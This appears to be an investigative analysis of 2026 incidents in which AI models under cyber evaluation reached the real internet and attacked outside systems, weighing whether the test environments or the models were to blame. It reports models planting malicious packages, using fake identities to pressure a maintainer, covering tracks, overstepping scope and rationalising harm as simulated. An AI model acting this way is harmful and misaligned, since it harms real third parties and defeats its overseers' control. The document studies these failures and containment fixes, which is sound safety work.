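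Irregular's claim is much more plausible if the unit is a network fault. Anthropic places all four of its incidents in the same evaluation environment, and according to OpenAI, Irregular said the related incidents at other developers came from that environment too. A missing block on outgoing traffic could explain every case, whichever scenario the model was working on. It could also explain why the repair was quick. Anthropic notified Irregular on 27 July, and Irregular says it had resolved the issue before Anthropic's disclosure on 30 July.

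However, Anthropic's models got online by three routes, which could have been three separate mistakes. At least one route seems to have stayed open for months after the January incident, because the research model used it again, probably in June. Irregular's network settings and change records would show whether one error opened all three routes, but the company has not published them. METR is investigating Anthropic's incidents under an agreement that gives it wide access to Anthropic's transcripts and employees, but Anthropic's description of the agreement does not mention Irregular's records.

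One network fault would not explain everything that went wrong, so "the same issue" is a poor description of it. The invented company's name was a separate mistake, and the broken command for giving up in the January run was Anthropic's error. It is still reasonable to call the open connection the shared cause, because it turned these smaller faults into incidents.

The broadest way to count the failures is by the working practice behind them. Anthropic attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular, and Irregular now plans to agree each test's setup and assumptions with its customers in writing. This suggests that the separate errors came from a common practice of telling a model it was offline without first confirming it. Counted this way, there was one failure at Irregular, but closing the connection would not have ended it, because the same practice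 could produce another false prompt about another setting.

Other evaluators' test environments have similar weaknesses. ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* describes how a firm called Frontier Security tested Kimi K3, a model developed by Moonshot AI. The environment blocked most of the internet but left the code-hosting site GitHub reachable so that the model could install software. Kimi K3 found the test's answers there and copied them. Irregular was not involved, and the model didn't break into anyone's systems.

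Frontier Security and Irregular each built a test environment that allowed more than they intended, and each learned this from what a model did in it. ComplexDiscovery warns against treating such cases as one failure, because different controls broke down in each. That is right for anyone deciding what to repair, since Frontier Security needed a narrower list of permitted sites, while Irregular needed to close a connection that should never have been open.

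## Whether the shared behaviour came from the test or from the models

A sealed environment would have prevented every break-in at Irregular, whatever the models were inclined to do. But the open connection only made it possible for the models to attack outside systems, and Irregular and Anthropic disagree about how much the models' own faults explain why they did.

### Irregular's view and Anthropic's change of mind

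Irregular does not believe that the name-match incident reveals anything particularly notable about the abilities or behaviour of any one model. Its reason is that the real company's site was an easy target. This is a good reason to draw no conclusions about ability, but it supports the claim about behaviour much less. Weak security explains why the attacks succeeded, but not why the models attacked a company outside the exercise or why Claude Opus 4.7 continued after acknowledging that the company was real.

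A better argument for Irregular's view is that separately trained models from several developers did similar things in the same environment, which makes the test the obvious common factor. But separately trained models can still share a weakness. Many of Anthropic's training environments are simulations, and the company suspects that this inclines its models to assume they are in a simulation whenever they are unsure. If other developers train their models in a similar way, their models may do the same.

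Anthropic also mainly blamed the test at first. In July, a week after starting its review, it called its incidents closer to operational failures than to failures of alignment. It based this view on the models' written reasoning, in which they regularly described the outside systems as part of a simulation. Anthropic changed its mind in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September. It now thinks the models' reasoning was biased towards concluding that the systems were simulated, despite considerable evidence against this.

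The assessment identifies two faults in the models: biased reasoning, which means interpreting evidence selectively to justify an action, and recklessness, which means continuing a task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic had seen both before. In an earlier business test, for example, Claude Fable 5 described price fixing as unethical, then justified it to itself and fixed prices. Anthropic considers the incidents at Irregular more severe than the behaviour in its earlier system cards, but not a new kind of misalignment.

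### Whether the models were honestly mistaken

If Mythos 5 sincerely believed it was in a simulation, the false prompt and the open connection would explain most of what it did. Anthropic's researchers tried to find out whether the belief was sincere and whether it affected the model's actions.

Separate copies of Mythos 5 each examined a single reply that the model had received from the systems it was using, and they judged 79% of the replies to be evidence of a real system. During the original run, the model clearly read the evidence that way after about 1% of its actions. It treated the evidence as part of the simulation 72% of the time and otherwise ignored the question of whether the system was real. The gap was smaller for the internal research model. Separate copies judged 66% of its evidence to be real, compared with 31% in the original run, although this comparison covers only the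 period when the model was actively considering the question.

Anthropic concludes that Mythos 5 could recognise the real internet but that the context of the run biased its judgement. The test may have caused part of that bias. The separate copies saw each reply without the earlier context, so they hadn't read the prompt's false statement that there was no internet access. A model that trusted this statement had some reason to look for another explanation for the replies.

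The researchers also paused the transcript at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it had decided to publish the malicious package, about 88% of its answers acknowledged that they might. That share fell to about 15% by the model's 250th action and was close to zero when it published the package. Evidence that the internet was real had been building up throughout, so an unbiased model should have become more likely to acknowledge the risk.

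Its answers also depended on their apparent audience. It acknowledged possible harm in 13% of ordinary answers and in 27% when the researchers described the answer as a private note. When it acknowledged some chance of harm, they asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases it changed its answer and said it was certain that the environment was simulated. It stopped or scaled back its actions in only 7%.

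In the most telling experiment, the researchers replayed the run from the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, and added technical details that made the internet look more real. The model then wrote that its target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%. But it still acted outside the exercise in about 45% of replays, much the same as without the added details. If the model had attacked because it mistakenly believed the target wasn't real, weakening that belief should have made the attack less common.

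When the system's reply included an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to upload it. So Mythos 5 took some account of whether its targets were real, but it needed near certainty that they were before it would stop. A model attacking computers that might belong to someone else should instead need near certainty that they are simulated before it continues.

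Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. When asked, it said that the company was real 89% of the time and that it had authorisation 75% of the time. Whenever the researchers then asked who had granted permission, it conceded that it had none. A registration record showing that the business was years old barely changed its behaviour, but the notices prohibiting access changed it a lot. This fits Irregular's view better than the Mythos 5 results do, because a prompt with clear limits might have prevented the attack. Still, the model knew that it was handling real people's data and never checked whether it was allowed to.

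The internal research model looks best in the original transcripts, because it stopped when it recognised a real company. But when Anthropic replayed the run from that point, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of attempts. It might have stopped later, but Anthropic can't say how likely that was. Google argues that its own incidents were not misalignment, since Gemini stopped in all three cases. Anthropic's replay result weakens that argument too. Three stops are better evidence than one, but without replays nobody knows how often Gemini would stop in the same position.

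Anthropic also looked for signs of hidden doubt in Mythos 5's internal activity, using a tool that translates that activity into ordinary language. Mythos 5 described the environment as simulated while taking 234 of its actions. For 44 of these, the tool produced a description suggesting that the model represented the environment as real. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence because the tool can produce false descriptions.

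### Comparing models in the same situation

Researchers can separate a model's effect from its environment's by changing one and keeping the other fixed. If different models behave differently in the same environment, the difference comes from the models. A behaviour that one model repeats across very different environments probably also comes from the model.

Suppose an evaluator runs each of two models 100 times in a sealed environment and 100 times in one with an open connection. Neither model reaches an outside system in the sealed environment. In the open one, the first model attacks an outside system in 20 runs and the second in 2. Sealing the environment would prevent all 22 attacks, and replacing the first model with one like the second would prevent 18 of them. The test and the model are both causes, and because either change would prevent the same 18 attacks, it makes no sense to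 divide the blame into shares that add up to 100%.

Anthropic made this kind of comparison by giving nine Claude models the same transcripts and letting each take the next turn. At the point where Mythos 5 had committed to its plan, it held back in about 23% of replays, the newer Claude Opus 5 in all of them, and Mythos 5.1 in about 85%. But at the point where the research model began attacking neighbouring machines in its transcript, Opus 5 almost never held back, while the much older Opus 4.6 did about 85% of the time, so no simple ranking of the models fits both results.

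Anthropic acknowledges a weakness in these replays, which is that a model taking over another model's transcript has to continue from actions it did not choose. The researchers therefore also built simulated hacking exercises that could only be solved by going outside the permitted systems. An AI model acting as an automated auditor simulated the surroundings. The researchers counted the runs in which the tested model did something severely harmful, such as faking an identity, planting a malicious package or breaking into an outside system.

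Over 150 runs, Mythos 5 did so 82% of the time, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic presents this as an improvement in its newer models, and relative to Mythos 5 it is. But the older Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6 scored lower still, at 22% and 21%, so the results suggest that Mythos 5 was unusually bad more than they show steady progress. Opus 4.7 had also attacked a real company in four separate runs, which shows that a fairly low score in this test doesn't rule out a serious incident.

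The figures do not estimate how often these models would attack real targets. The auditor tried to draw out bad behaviour, and other AI models did the scoring, although Anthropic's staff read flagged transcripts. Anthropic also does not know how often a model in normal use would face an impossible task with unclear limits. Most importantly, in every run with a severely harmful action, the model wrote, correctly, that the environment was fake, or at least that the people in it were. A model might behave better among real people, although Mythos 5's conduct at Irregular is a reason to doubt it.

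Anthropic also ran simulations of ordinary programming and data tasks that a model could finish only by testing or breaking the limits of its environment. Mythos 5 attempted this in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. Anthropic calls Mythos 5 the most likely to try, but in its own results the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried more often, in 70% of runs. The behaviour therefore isn't confined to Mythos 5, or to tests that ask a model to act as an attacker.

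Anthropic's training of Mythos 5 provides more direct evidence of a cause within the model. Anthropic made two versions and trained one of them on impossible tasks that rewarded it only for accepting failure. The version without this training scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but employees found it much more usable, and Anthropic chose it. The company now calls leaving out the training a mistake.

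In a later experiment, Anthropic's researchers gave a partly trained Mythos 5 a wider range of such exercises. On a ten-point scale where higher scores mean more biased reasoning, this version averaged about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the finished Mythos 5. Both took the same tests, so the difference came from training. Anthropic has still not found a single root cause.

### Seven models in the UK AI Security Institute's test

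UK AISI's July 2026 test is especially useful because Irregular did not build the environment and the internet connection was deliberate. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute was comparing an existing simulated network with a new one and tested seven models on them. Mythos 5 had 43 runs, GPT-5.6 Sol had 35, and the other five models had 44 in total. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of the Mythos 5 runs were affected.

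| Model | Runs | Runs with an out-of-scope action | Share of runs | Out-of-scope actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 2 |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

The difference between Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is unlikely to be due to chance. If both models were equally likely to go out of scope and the runs were independent, Mythos 5 would account for at least nine of their ten affected runs only about 2% of the time. The absence of affected runs among the other five models is harder to interpret, because a weaker model may never get far enough to try going out of scope.

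But the runs were not fully independent, so the 2% figure is only a rough guide. One Mythos 5 agent posted public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for using accounts and files it had left behind. Later agents found and used them. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol used an access token that another developer's agent had left in public. GPT-5.6 Sol might have had no affected run without that token, and some of the nine Mythos 5 runs may also have depended on earlier ones.

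The models' actions also differed in severity. GPT-5.6 Sol opened accounts with outside services and exposed a server containing attack code to the internet, though there is no evidence that anyone else's system connected to it. In the most serious Mythos 5 run, the model tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and UK AISI found no resulting harm.

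The test contributed to this behaviour too. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task without going out of scope. If Mythos 5 had more of these runs than the other models, the table exaggerates the difference between them. But the faulty prompt can't fully explain the behaviour, because in other runs the agent went out of scope even though it had everything it needed to solve the task as intended.

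Mythos 5 has attacked outsiders in tests by two evaluators, Irregular and UK AISI. In both tests, it tried to reach a simulated target by putting malicious code into public software. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that UK AISI gave the model internet access deliberately, so only Irregular's test combined an accidental connection with a false prompt. Irregular's mistake and false prompt therefore can't be necessary for this behaviour.

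The two tests still had a lot in common. In both, the model had a difficult hacking task and no clear rules for using the internet, and the usual protections against misuse were switched off. The results are good evidence that Mythos 5 behaves badly under those conditions, but weak evidence about how it behaves in ordinary use.

It is also unclear what Mythos 5 believed during the UK test. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, it reasoned that "GitHub is genuinely real" but apparently still concluded that the project's developers were part of the exercise. That conclusion was convenient for the model, and UK AISI had said nothing to suggest that GitHub's users were taking part.

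### The October investigations

UK AISI and Anthropic published separate studies of this behaviour on 23 October. AISI (2026) maintains that an evaluation environment must prevent harm even when a model misbehaves. AISI also studied the model because people increasingly let models carry out long tasks unsupervised.

Anthropic again used replays. From one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 began the attack on the GitHub project in 83% of replays, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models (Kumari, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*). All the models had the same history, so the environment can't explain a gap that large. The gap may still overstate how much more dangerous Mythos 5 is, because only Mythos 5 was continuing its own work. In the September experiments, within a few turns, its recent actions could outweigh an instruction to stay in scope.

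UK AISI rebuilt its evaluation as a simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that Mythos 5 often justified its attacks with invalid arguments that the people it targeted were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people.

The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that researchers gave Mythos 5 a standard summary of its actions so far, then either let it continue or asked whether continuing would be harmful. When they edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, the model attacked just as often.

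This seems to conflict with Anthropic's September result, in which an explicit statement that the host was real stopped Mythos 5 from uploading its package as planned. The position of the warning may explain the difference. Anthropic put its statement in the reply the model read just before acting, while UK AISI put its warning in a summary of earlier events. The scenarios also differed, so this is only a possible explanation.

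The people in UK AISI's experiments were simulated, as Mythos 5 said, so it may have noticed something artificial and given poor reasons for a correct conclusion. The researchers' best answer to this objection is that the model also attacked when it accepted in its answers that real people would suffer. They recommend that evaluators treat harmful actions as important evidence of an alignment failure even if the model writes that it is in a simulation. This is sensible because a model that excuses harm whenever it suspects a simulation is dangerous if it can't reliably recognise one.

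In these experiments, Järviniemi and colleagues found similar problems in other models across providers, although the problems were particularly prominent in Mythos 5. The general weakness may therefore be common among leading models, as Irregular's comments imply.

XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI also disagree about whether the newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised that they were in a test. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test could still cause harm elsewhere. Recognising a test can also make behaviour worse, as it seemed to do in Anthropic's simulations, where models treated harm to fake targets as acceptable.

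On 24 November, Anthropic published another comparison, from a test called Siren. It gave six Claude models routine tasks in deliberately weakened environments and recorded whether they misused resources outside the permitted area. Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026) reports that this happened in 25.8% of scenarios for Mythos 5, 12.7% for Mythos 5.1, and between 0.6% and 1.6% for Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 series. Stating the rules explicitly reduced attempts to get past the limits. The results therefore depended on both the model and the design of the test. But Siren was another artificial test, so it can't show whether the newest models would behave as well outside one.

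Overall, the evidence supports Irregular's explanation of the access and Anthropic's explanation of Mythos 5's conduct. Anthropic's training probably made Mythos 5's attack much more likely. The evidence about Opus 4.7 is more mixed. Outsiders have too little information to judge what caused the behaviour of the OpenAI, Meta and Google models that ran at Irregular.

### What Irregular could compare

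A developer can replay an incident with all of its own models, as Anthropic did, but it doesn't normally have access to a rival's unreleased ones. Irregular has already run several developers' models in the same environment. It could calculate how often each one looked beyond the simulated target, attacked a real system it found, and stopped after recognising that the system was real. The published accounts suggest that the models differed, since Gemini reportedly stopped at real targets and Opus 4.7 did not. Irregular could also check its transcripts to see whether Google's account is right.

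Counting incidents alone could give the wrong answer, because models can differ in how many runs they had and how often they had the chance to attack. Suppose model A attacked the real bakery, Hartwell Loaves, in 6 of its 6,000 runs, and model B attacked it in 2 of its 500. A had more incidents, but B's rate per run is four times as high. If A came across the bakery's website in only 8 runs and B in 40, however, then A attacked the bakery in 75% of the runs in which it had the chance, and B in only 5%.

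Irregular has published none of the numbers needed for this calculation. Its overall incident rate combines all its customers and models. To compare the models, outsiders would need to know how many runs each model had in the affected scenarios, how many of those runs had an open connection, and in how many the model found a real outside system. They would also need to know how many times a model found such a system and left it alone, including in runs for any customer that had no incident.

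Anthropic has supplied part of this for its own models. Its July search covered the roughly 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. But that total includes runs in which the model never looked beyond its target, so it doesn't show how often Claude resisted an opportunity.

Even complete records from Irregular would need careful interpretation, because the models ran at different times and developers may have used different prompts or left different protections on. Irregular could reduce these differences by running all the models again in a sealed copy of the environment, with a simulated version of the outside website. Irregular would need every developer's cooperation, which evaluators can't count on. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* describes a case in which UK AISI did not get a model to test before its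 release.

### METR's investigation

METR's investigation covers all four of Anthropic's incidents. Anthropic announced the agreement in September. It initially ran for eight weeks and could be extended, and Anthropic said it intended to give METR as much time as it needed. METR can also read transcripts from outside the incident period.

Eight weeks from the announcement would have been early November, and METR does not appear to have published any findings about the incidents by late November. UK AISI also planned to have METR review its July test, but in August they were still deciding what the review would cover.

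METR published two other pieces of work on Anthropic in the meantime. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed one section of a report that Anthropic had written in August. They describe their review as relatively lightweight and relied only on that report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it removed nothing. In November, METR reported on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* makes clear that this work was separate from the investigation of the incidents.

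METR may be able to use its access to a wider set of transcripts to find the runs in which Claude could have attacked an outside system but did not. It could then estimate how often Claude misbehaved when it had the opportunity. To make the same estimate for OpenAI's, Meta's and Google's models, METR would need transcripts that Anthropic can't provide.

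## Who controls each part of a test on the evaluator's machines

Irregular and the developer whose model was being tested each controlled part of a test. Irregular built the simulated networks, the developers supplied the models, and Anthropic wrote instructions for its own models. Each company knew its own part much better than the other's, which helps to explain why nobody noticed an open internet connection for months.

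### Seven layers of a test

Irregular wrote the scenarios. Its engineers chose the fictional company's name, which matched a real domain because of a human error, according to CTech, an Israeli technology news site. Irregular now recommends checking names again before each run. Evaluators can also avoid the problem entirely by using endings such as ".example" and ".test", which internet standards reserve so that nobody can register them, but a model may recognise such a name as artificial. Another option is to buy the invented domain, which costs a few dollars a year and keeps everyone else from using it.

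A scenario can also refer to the outside world in less obvious places. For example, the instructions in one scenario named a package that was missing from PyPI, and Mythos 5 published it. Irregular probably wrote those instructions, although Anthropic doesn't say so. To catch such references, a reviewer would have had to check every package, domain and email address in the simulated files, as well as the company's name.

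Irregular was also responsible for keeping the network closed. Lahav told Bloomberg that the company's "isolation guards" were not set up as intended, and blamed human error and time pressure. But it isn't clear which machines were Irregular's and which were Anthropic's. Anthropic writes that its models reached the internet "from within or while interacting with" Irregular's environment. It also says the tests ran on dedicated infrastructure, separate from its own sensitive systems, but doesn't say who operated that infrastructure. The broken command for giving up in the January run was part of Anthropic's software, so Anthropic supplied at least some of the tooling around the model.

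An engineer can check a network by trying to reach a public address from inside it. Trying this only from the model's starting machine would have exposed the fault in the Opus 4.7 runs. It could have missed the other three incidents, because two models reached the internet through the target machines and Mythos 5 used credentials it found. To catch those, the engineer would have had to try every machine with every account in the scenario. It is simpler to block all outgoing traffic at the outer edge of the environment, then test the block from inside. Reading the settings is not enough, because an engineer who misunderstood a setting when choosing it may misunderstand it again when checking it.

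Anthropic describes the prompt as its own, and Nevo told Globes that Irregular couldn't see the instructions Anthropic gave the model. But Irregular's post describes instructions that contained the fictional company's name and the target's internal addresses. Both accounts could be true if Irregular gave the model a task description and Anthropic gave it a general prompt, but neither company has confirmed this. Before a run, someone should check each factual statement in the prompt against measurements of the environment, and should not start the run if they disagree.

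The developers decided which safeguards to leave on. OpenAI says its models, like Anthropic's, ran with reduced safeguards. Anthropic believes the protections on its released models would have blocked what its models did. The mistake was removing those protections before anyone had confirmed that the network was closed. A developer can prevent this by withholding the less protected model until the environment passes a containment test. It doesn't need the evaluator's agreement, since the evaluator can't run the model without access.

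None of the published accounts specifies whose job it was to watch the runs. Anthropic writes that both companies could have taken measures to prevent the incidents or make them less likely. If each company expected the other to watch, neither would have seen a reason to add its own monitoring. An automatic alert for any successful outgoing connection would have worked no matter which company received it.

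Anthropic kept transcripts of its own runs and found its first three incidents within a day of starting to look, so it could have found them much earlier. Meta also had detailed records. EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026) reports that Meta's security team reviewed more than 10,000 records of its model's activity. According to the article, Meta said the model, a pre-release version of Muse Spark 1.1, had accessed information and changed a website's database during a test in early July. OpenAI based its account on Irregular's investigation and doesn't say whether it had its own transcripts. Software that searched each batch of transcripts for contact with public addresses would have found the incidents sooner, though not always in time to stop them.

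Both Anthropic and Irregular could stop testing altogether. Anthropic halted all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it found the first suspicious transcripts, and Irregular paused the affected tests. Neither has said who could stop a single run in progress, or whether anyone was on duty during runs that lasted up to 34 hours. The environment's automatic timer shut down only the target and left the model running. A better automatic control would have stopped the model as soon as it made an outside connection.

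| Layer | Who held it | What went wrong | Check that would have caught it | What the published accounts leave open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario and target names | Irregular | An invented name matched a real domain, and a package name was free for anyone to take | Look up every outside name on the day of the run | Who wrote the instructions naming the package |
| Network access | Irregular | Isolation was not set up as intended | Try to reach a public address from every machine, with every account | Who operated the machines on which the models started; which settings were wrong |
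| Prompt and stated scope | Anthropic, for its own models | The prompt said there was no internet access and set no limits on where to search | Compare the prompt with the measured environment | Who wrote the prompts for OpenAI, Meta and Google |
| Model safeguards | The developers | Anthropic removed protections before anyone had confirmed isolation | Withhold the model until the environment passes a containment test | Which safeguards Meta and Google left on |
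| Live monitoring | Unknown | Nobody noticed the models' outside connections in time | Automatic alert for any outgoing connection | Whose job it was |
| Transcript storage | Anthropic and Meta had records of their models' activity | Anthropic did not find its January incident until September | Search each batch for contact with public addresses | What OpenAI and Google held; who kept the network logs |
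| Power to stop a run | Anthropic and Irregular could each halt testing | Nobody stopped the runs in time | Automatic stop on any outside connection, with regular drills | Who could stop a single run, and whether anyone was on duty |

### How the misunderstanding worked

Anthropic attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding, which arose from this division of control. Anthropic wrote the sentence telling Claude that it was offline, but Irregular controlled the settings that determined whether that was true.

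Irregular runs some tests with internet access, so a connection would not always have alarmed its engineers. Anthropic's staff had no reason to find the prompt unusual, because most of the company's cyber evaluations run offline. Only someone who knew both what the prompt said and how the network behaved could have seen the mistake.

Electricians face a similar problem when they work on wiring that someone else controls. A "power off" sign doesn't cut the power, so an electrician may get a shock if the person who hung the sign can't reach the fuse box and the person at the fuse box can't see the sign. Electricians therefore test a wire before touching it, regardless of the sign.

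Irregular's two founders describe the mistake differently. Lahav's account implies that the tests should have been offline and that Anthropic's prompt described the plan correctly. Nevo says Anthropic's settings led the model to believe it was in a different environment, which puts more of the blame on the prompt.

Lahav's version fits the other evidence better. OpenAI also says that its tests at Irregular were supposed to be isolated, and its models were given the same false information. The two customers probably relied on what Irregular had told them, or on a plan that Irregular shared, rather than independently misunderstanding what they had ordered. If so, Irregular did not need to see Anthropic's prompt to know that the network should be closed.

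Seeing the prompt could still have helped, but only if someone had also tested the network. Anthropic says neither company knew about the open connection, so an engineer at Irregular who read the prompt would probably have agreed with it.

### How the companies assign responsibility

Anthropic wrote that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". This describes its approach to repairs and doesn't admit sole fault. The same post says that many factors contributed and that the evaluation partner chose the fictional company's name. Anthropic calls its approach a blameless postmortem, an engineering practice in which reviewers look for weaknesses in a process instead of people to punish. The practice may help engineers speak more openly, but it leaves readers knowing less about who did what.

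OpenAI and Meta both blame a misconfiguration. OpenAI also writes that the testing setup "combined with the advancing capabilities of the recent models" to let them go too far. It promised to review its approach but doesn't identify anything it should have checked itself before the tests at Irregular. ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of 'misconfigurations'* shows that outsiders saw several developers pointing to the same small contractor.

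Lahav accepts that "there was one failure on our end". Nevo says the malicious package incident resulted from a combination of Irregular's environment and Anthropic's. He also told Globes that not all the cases found at Anthropic involved his firm, but Anthropic says all four of its incidents happened in tests by the same partner. Nevo may have been counting the UK AISI incident, which also involved an Anthropic model.

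Developers may have contributed to the time pressure that Lahav mentions, because Irregular has to finish its tests before a model's release and the developer chooses the release date. No company has said who set the deadlines for the affected tests, or whether anyone asked for more time. If a release date left no time to check the network, the developer that chose it would share responsibility for the missing check.

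One expert quoted in The Record, a cybersecurity news site, objected to Irregular's talk of a single failure, saying that a shared root cause is "not the same thing as a single incident". The distinction matters for assigning responsibility as well as for counting incidents. Lahav's admission covers the open connection, but not the badly chosen name or the failure to notice what the models were doing. All the companies have a reason to choose their words carefully, because the legal consequences may depend on who was at fault.

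### Whether the evaluator or the developer is answerable

Irregular ran the network, which is a good reason to hold it accountable. A developer can't change the firewall on machines it doesn't operate. Irregular also sells AI security expertise, so its customers could reasonably expect it to know whether its own environment was connected to the internet. A single fix at Irregular protected every customer, including any that would not have checked the network themselves.

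Irregular's main defence is that it could not see Anthropic's instructions. That is a weak defence for the open connection, because a sealed network would have kept the models away from real companies whatever the instructions were. It is a better defence for the models' confusion, because Irregular could not correct a false statement it had never seen.

The case against the developer starts with its decision to supply a model without the usual safeguards. The developer knows more than anyone else about how its model behaves, and it chooses which protections to remove. Anthropic also had the transcripts, and it could easily have checked that the environment was isolated. Its models could issue commands from inside the environment, so a short script could have tried to open a public website from there before each run. That would have exposed the direct connection in the Opus 4.7 runs.

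Hiring a specialist doesn't excuse a developer from making the simplest possible check before it hands over a model that can break into real companies. The developer does have some reason to leave a full inspection to the specialist, because few customers could inspect every machine in an environment that another company built, and Irregular might have had to protect other customers' secrets during such an inspection.

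The evaluator should be responsible for sealing the environment, and the developer should also be responsible for withholding a less protected model until somebody has shown that the seal works. Based on the published evidence, Irregular bears most of the responsibility for the open connection, while Anthropic bears more of the responsibility for the false prompt and for the months its incidents went undetected. OpenAI, Meta and Google have said too little about what they could see to support a similar judgement.

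UK AISI controlled nearly every part of the test in its July incident. It ran the network, wrote the prompt, switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers and monitored the traffic. It found the problem in three days, while Anthropic took about eight months to find its January incident. Having one organisation in charge therefore probably helps with detection, but it did not prevent the July incident.

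UK AISI later made a configuration error of its own. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a simulated company network that the institute built with the American security firm SpecterOps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the network's security design, but an error in the router let a model disguise its traffic as internal and reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones. No real organisation is reported to have been affected, but the error made the test easier than the institute had intended. A competent evaluator with expert help can still make setup errors, so containment should not depend on getting every setting right.

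### What developers and governments have changed

UK AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations after the July incident. On 1 October, the institute said in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of its evaluation work. It had tightened its controls on internet access, begun monitoring evaluations in real time, and reassessed the design of its tests and environments. NCSC supported the work, which the institute describes as a first phase.

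These changes address the layers that failed in the institute's own test. The institute can enforce them relatively easily because it runs the machines. A developer has to get the same protections from a contractor and then check whether they are in place.

Anthropic promised in July to check the companies it relies on more rigorously. On 31 August, it described the changes it had made over the previous month. These include security requirements for outside evaluators, according to *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents*, a blog post by the compliance company Captain Compliance. The post describes the new approach as defence in depth, which means using several barriers so that no single failure is enough to cause harm.

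Irregular's customers share an environment, so one large customer's requirements could protect the others. If Anthropic insists on a better outer firewall, for example, Meta's tests may benefit. But if each developer demands different settings, engineers will have more configurations to get right, often in a hurry. Developers would do better to agree on a common minimum set of controls, which each could ask to tighten but not loosen.

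OpenAI announced its own review on 4 August, to examine how it identifies riskier evaluations, agrees their scope, and decides on requests for internet access or lower safeguards. It said it would also set expectations for isolation, credential handling, monitoring, and when to stop a test, and establish clearer procedures for reporting incidents. This is a good list because most of the items concern decisions that a developer and an evaluator have to make together. OpenAI planned the review for "the coming weeks" but does not appear to have published the results by early December.

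In November, OpenAI announced a separate programme that places staff from four outside organisations inside the company as "embedded assessors". Researchers quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) complained that the assessors' access is narrow. For example, no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI says it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Even with wider access to OpenAI, an assessor would not see how Irregular had configured its network, so the programme can't replace the review of outside testing.

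The Australian Signals Directorate, a government cybersecurity and intelligence agency, published more general advice on 12 November in *Securing AI testing environments* (2026). The advice is mainly for senior managers who authorise tests of AI models' hacking ability. It covers tests in which somebody has reduced or disabled a model's safeguards, as the developers did at Irregular.

The directorate warns testers not to rely only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. That advice applies to Anthropic's tests, in which the prompt described a barrier that did not exist. The directorate also recommends working out in advance how a model could misuse its tools, permissions or network access. Someone who had done this for the Mythos 5 scenario might have asked what would happen if the model tried to publish the missing package.

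Other recommendations would have helped less in some cases. The directorate advises testers to limit permissions and use short-lived credentials that they can quickly revoke. Mythos 5 got online almost at once, so credentials that expired after a few hours would probably not have stopped it. Credentials that gave no access to the internet would have blocked that route. The directorate also tells organisations to test their emergency shutdown procedures. A drill at Irregular would have forced the companies to decide who could stop a run and how that person would learn that something was wrong.

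### A right to find out later

An evaluator may discover a fault months after a test ends. A commentary in SC Media, a cybersecurity publication, argues that customers should then have a contractual right to have the evaluator check their past runs for the faulty configuration and report the result.

Most contracts for security tests cover a particular job. They list the targets, the forbidden systems and the conditions for stopping, and they require the tester to warn the customer if something goes wrong during that customer's test. But a fault in a shared environment may be discovered during another customer's test, so the commentary also proposes a duty to warn every customer whose runs used the faulty equipment. This duty would apply only to serious faults, so that customers aren't notified of every minor bug.

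The evaluator can do this only if it keeps a record of how it set up each run. The commentary lists what the record should contain, including the version of the environment, the network access that was really in force, the targets, and the model's safeguards. A record of one run against the simulated bakery Hartwell Loaves might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Run number | 0417 |
| Start and end | 3 June, 09:10, to 4 June, 02:40 |
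| Environment version | 7.2 |
| Intended network access | None |
| Measured network access | None from the starting machine; other machines not tested |
| Targets | Two simulated machines at Hartwell Loaves; name last checked on 14 February |
| Model and safeguards | Pre-release model A; classifiers off, safety training on |
| Equipment shared with other customers | Internet gateway |
| Evidence kept | Transcript and network log, archive number 2093 |

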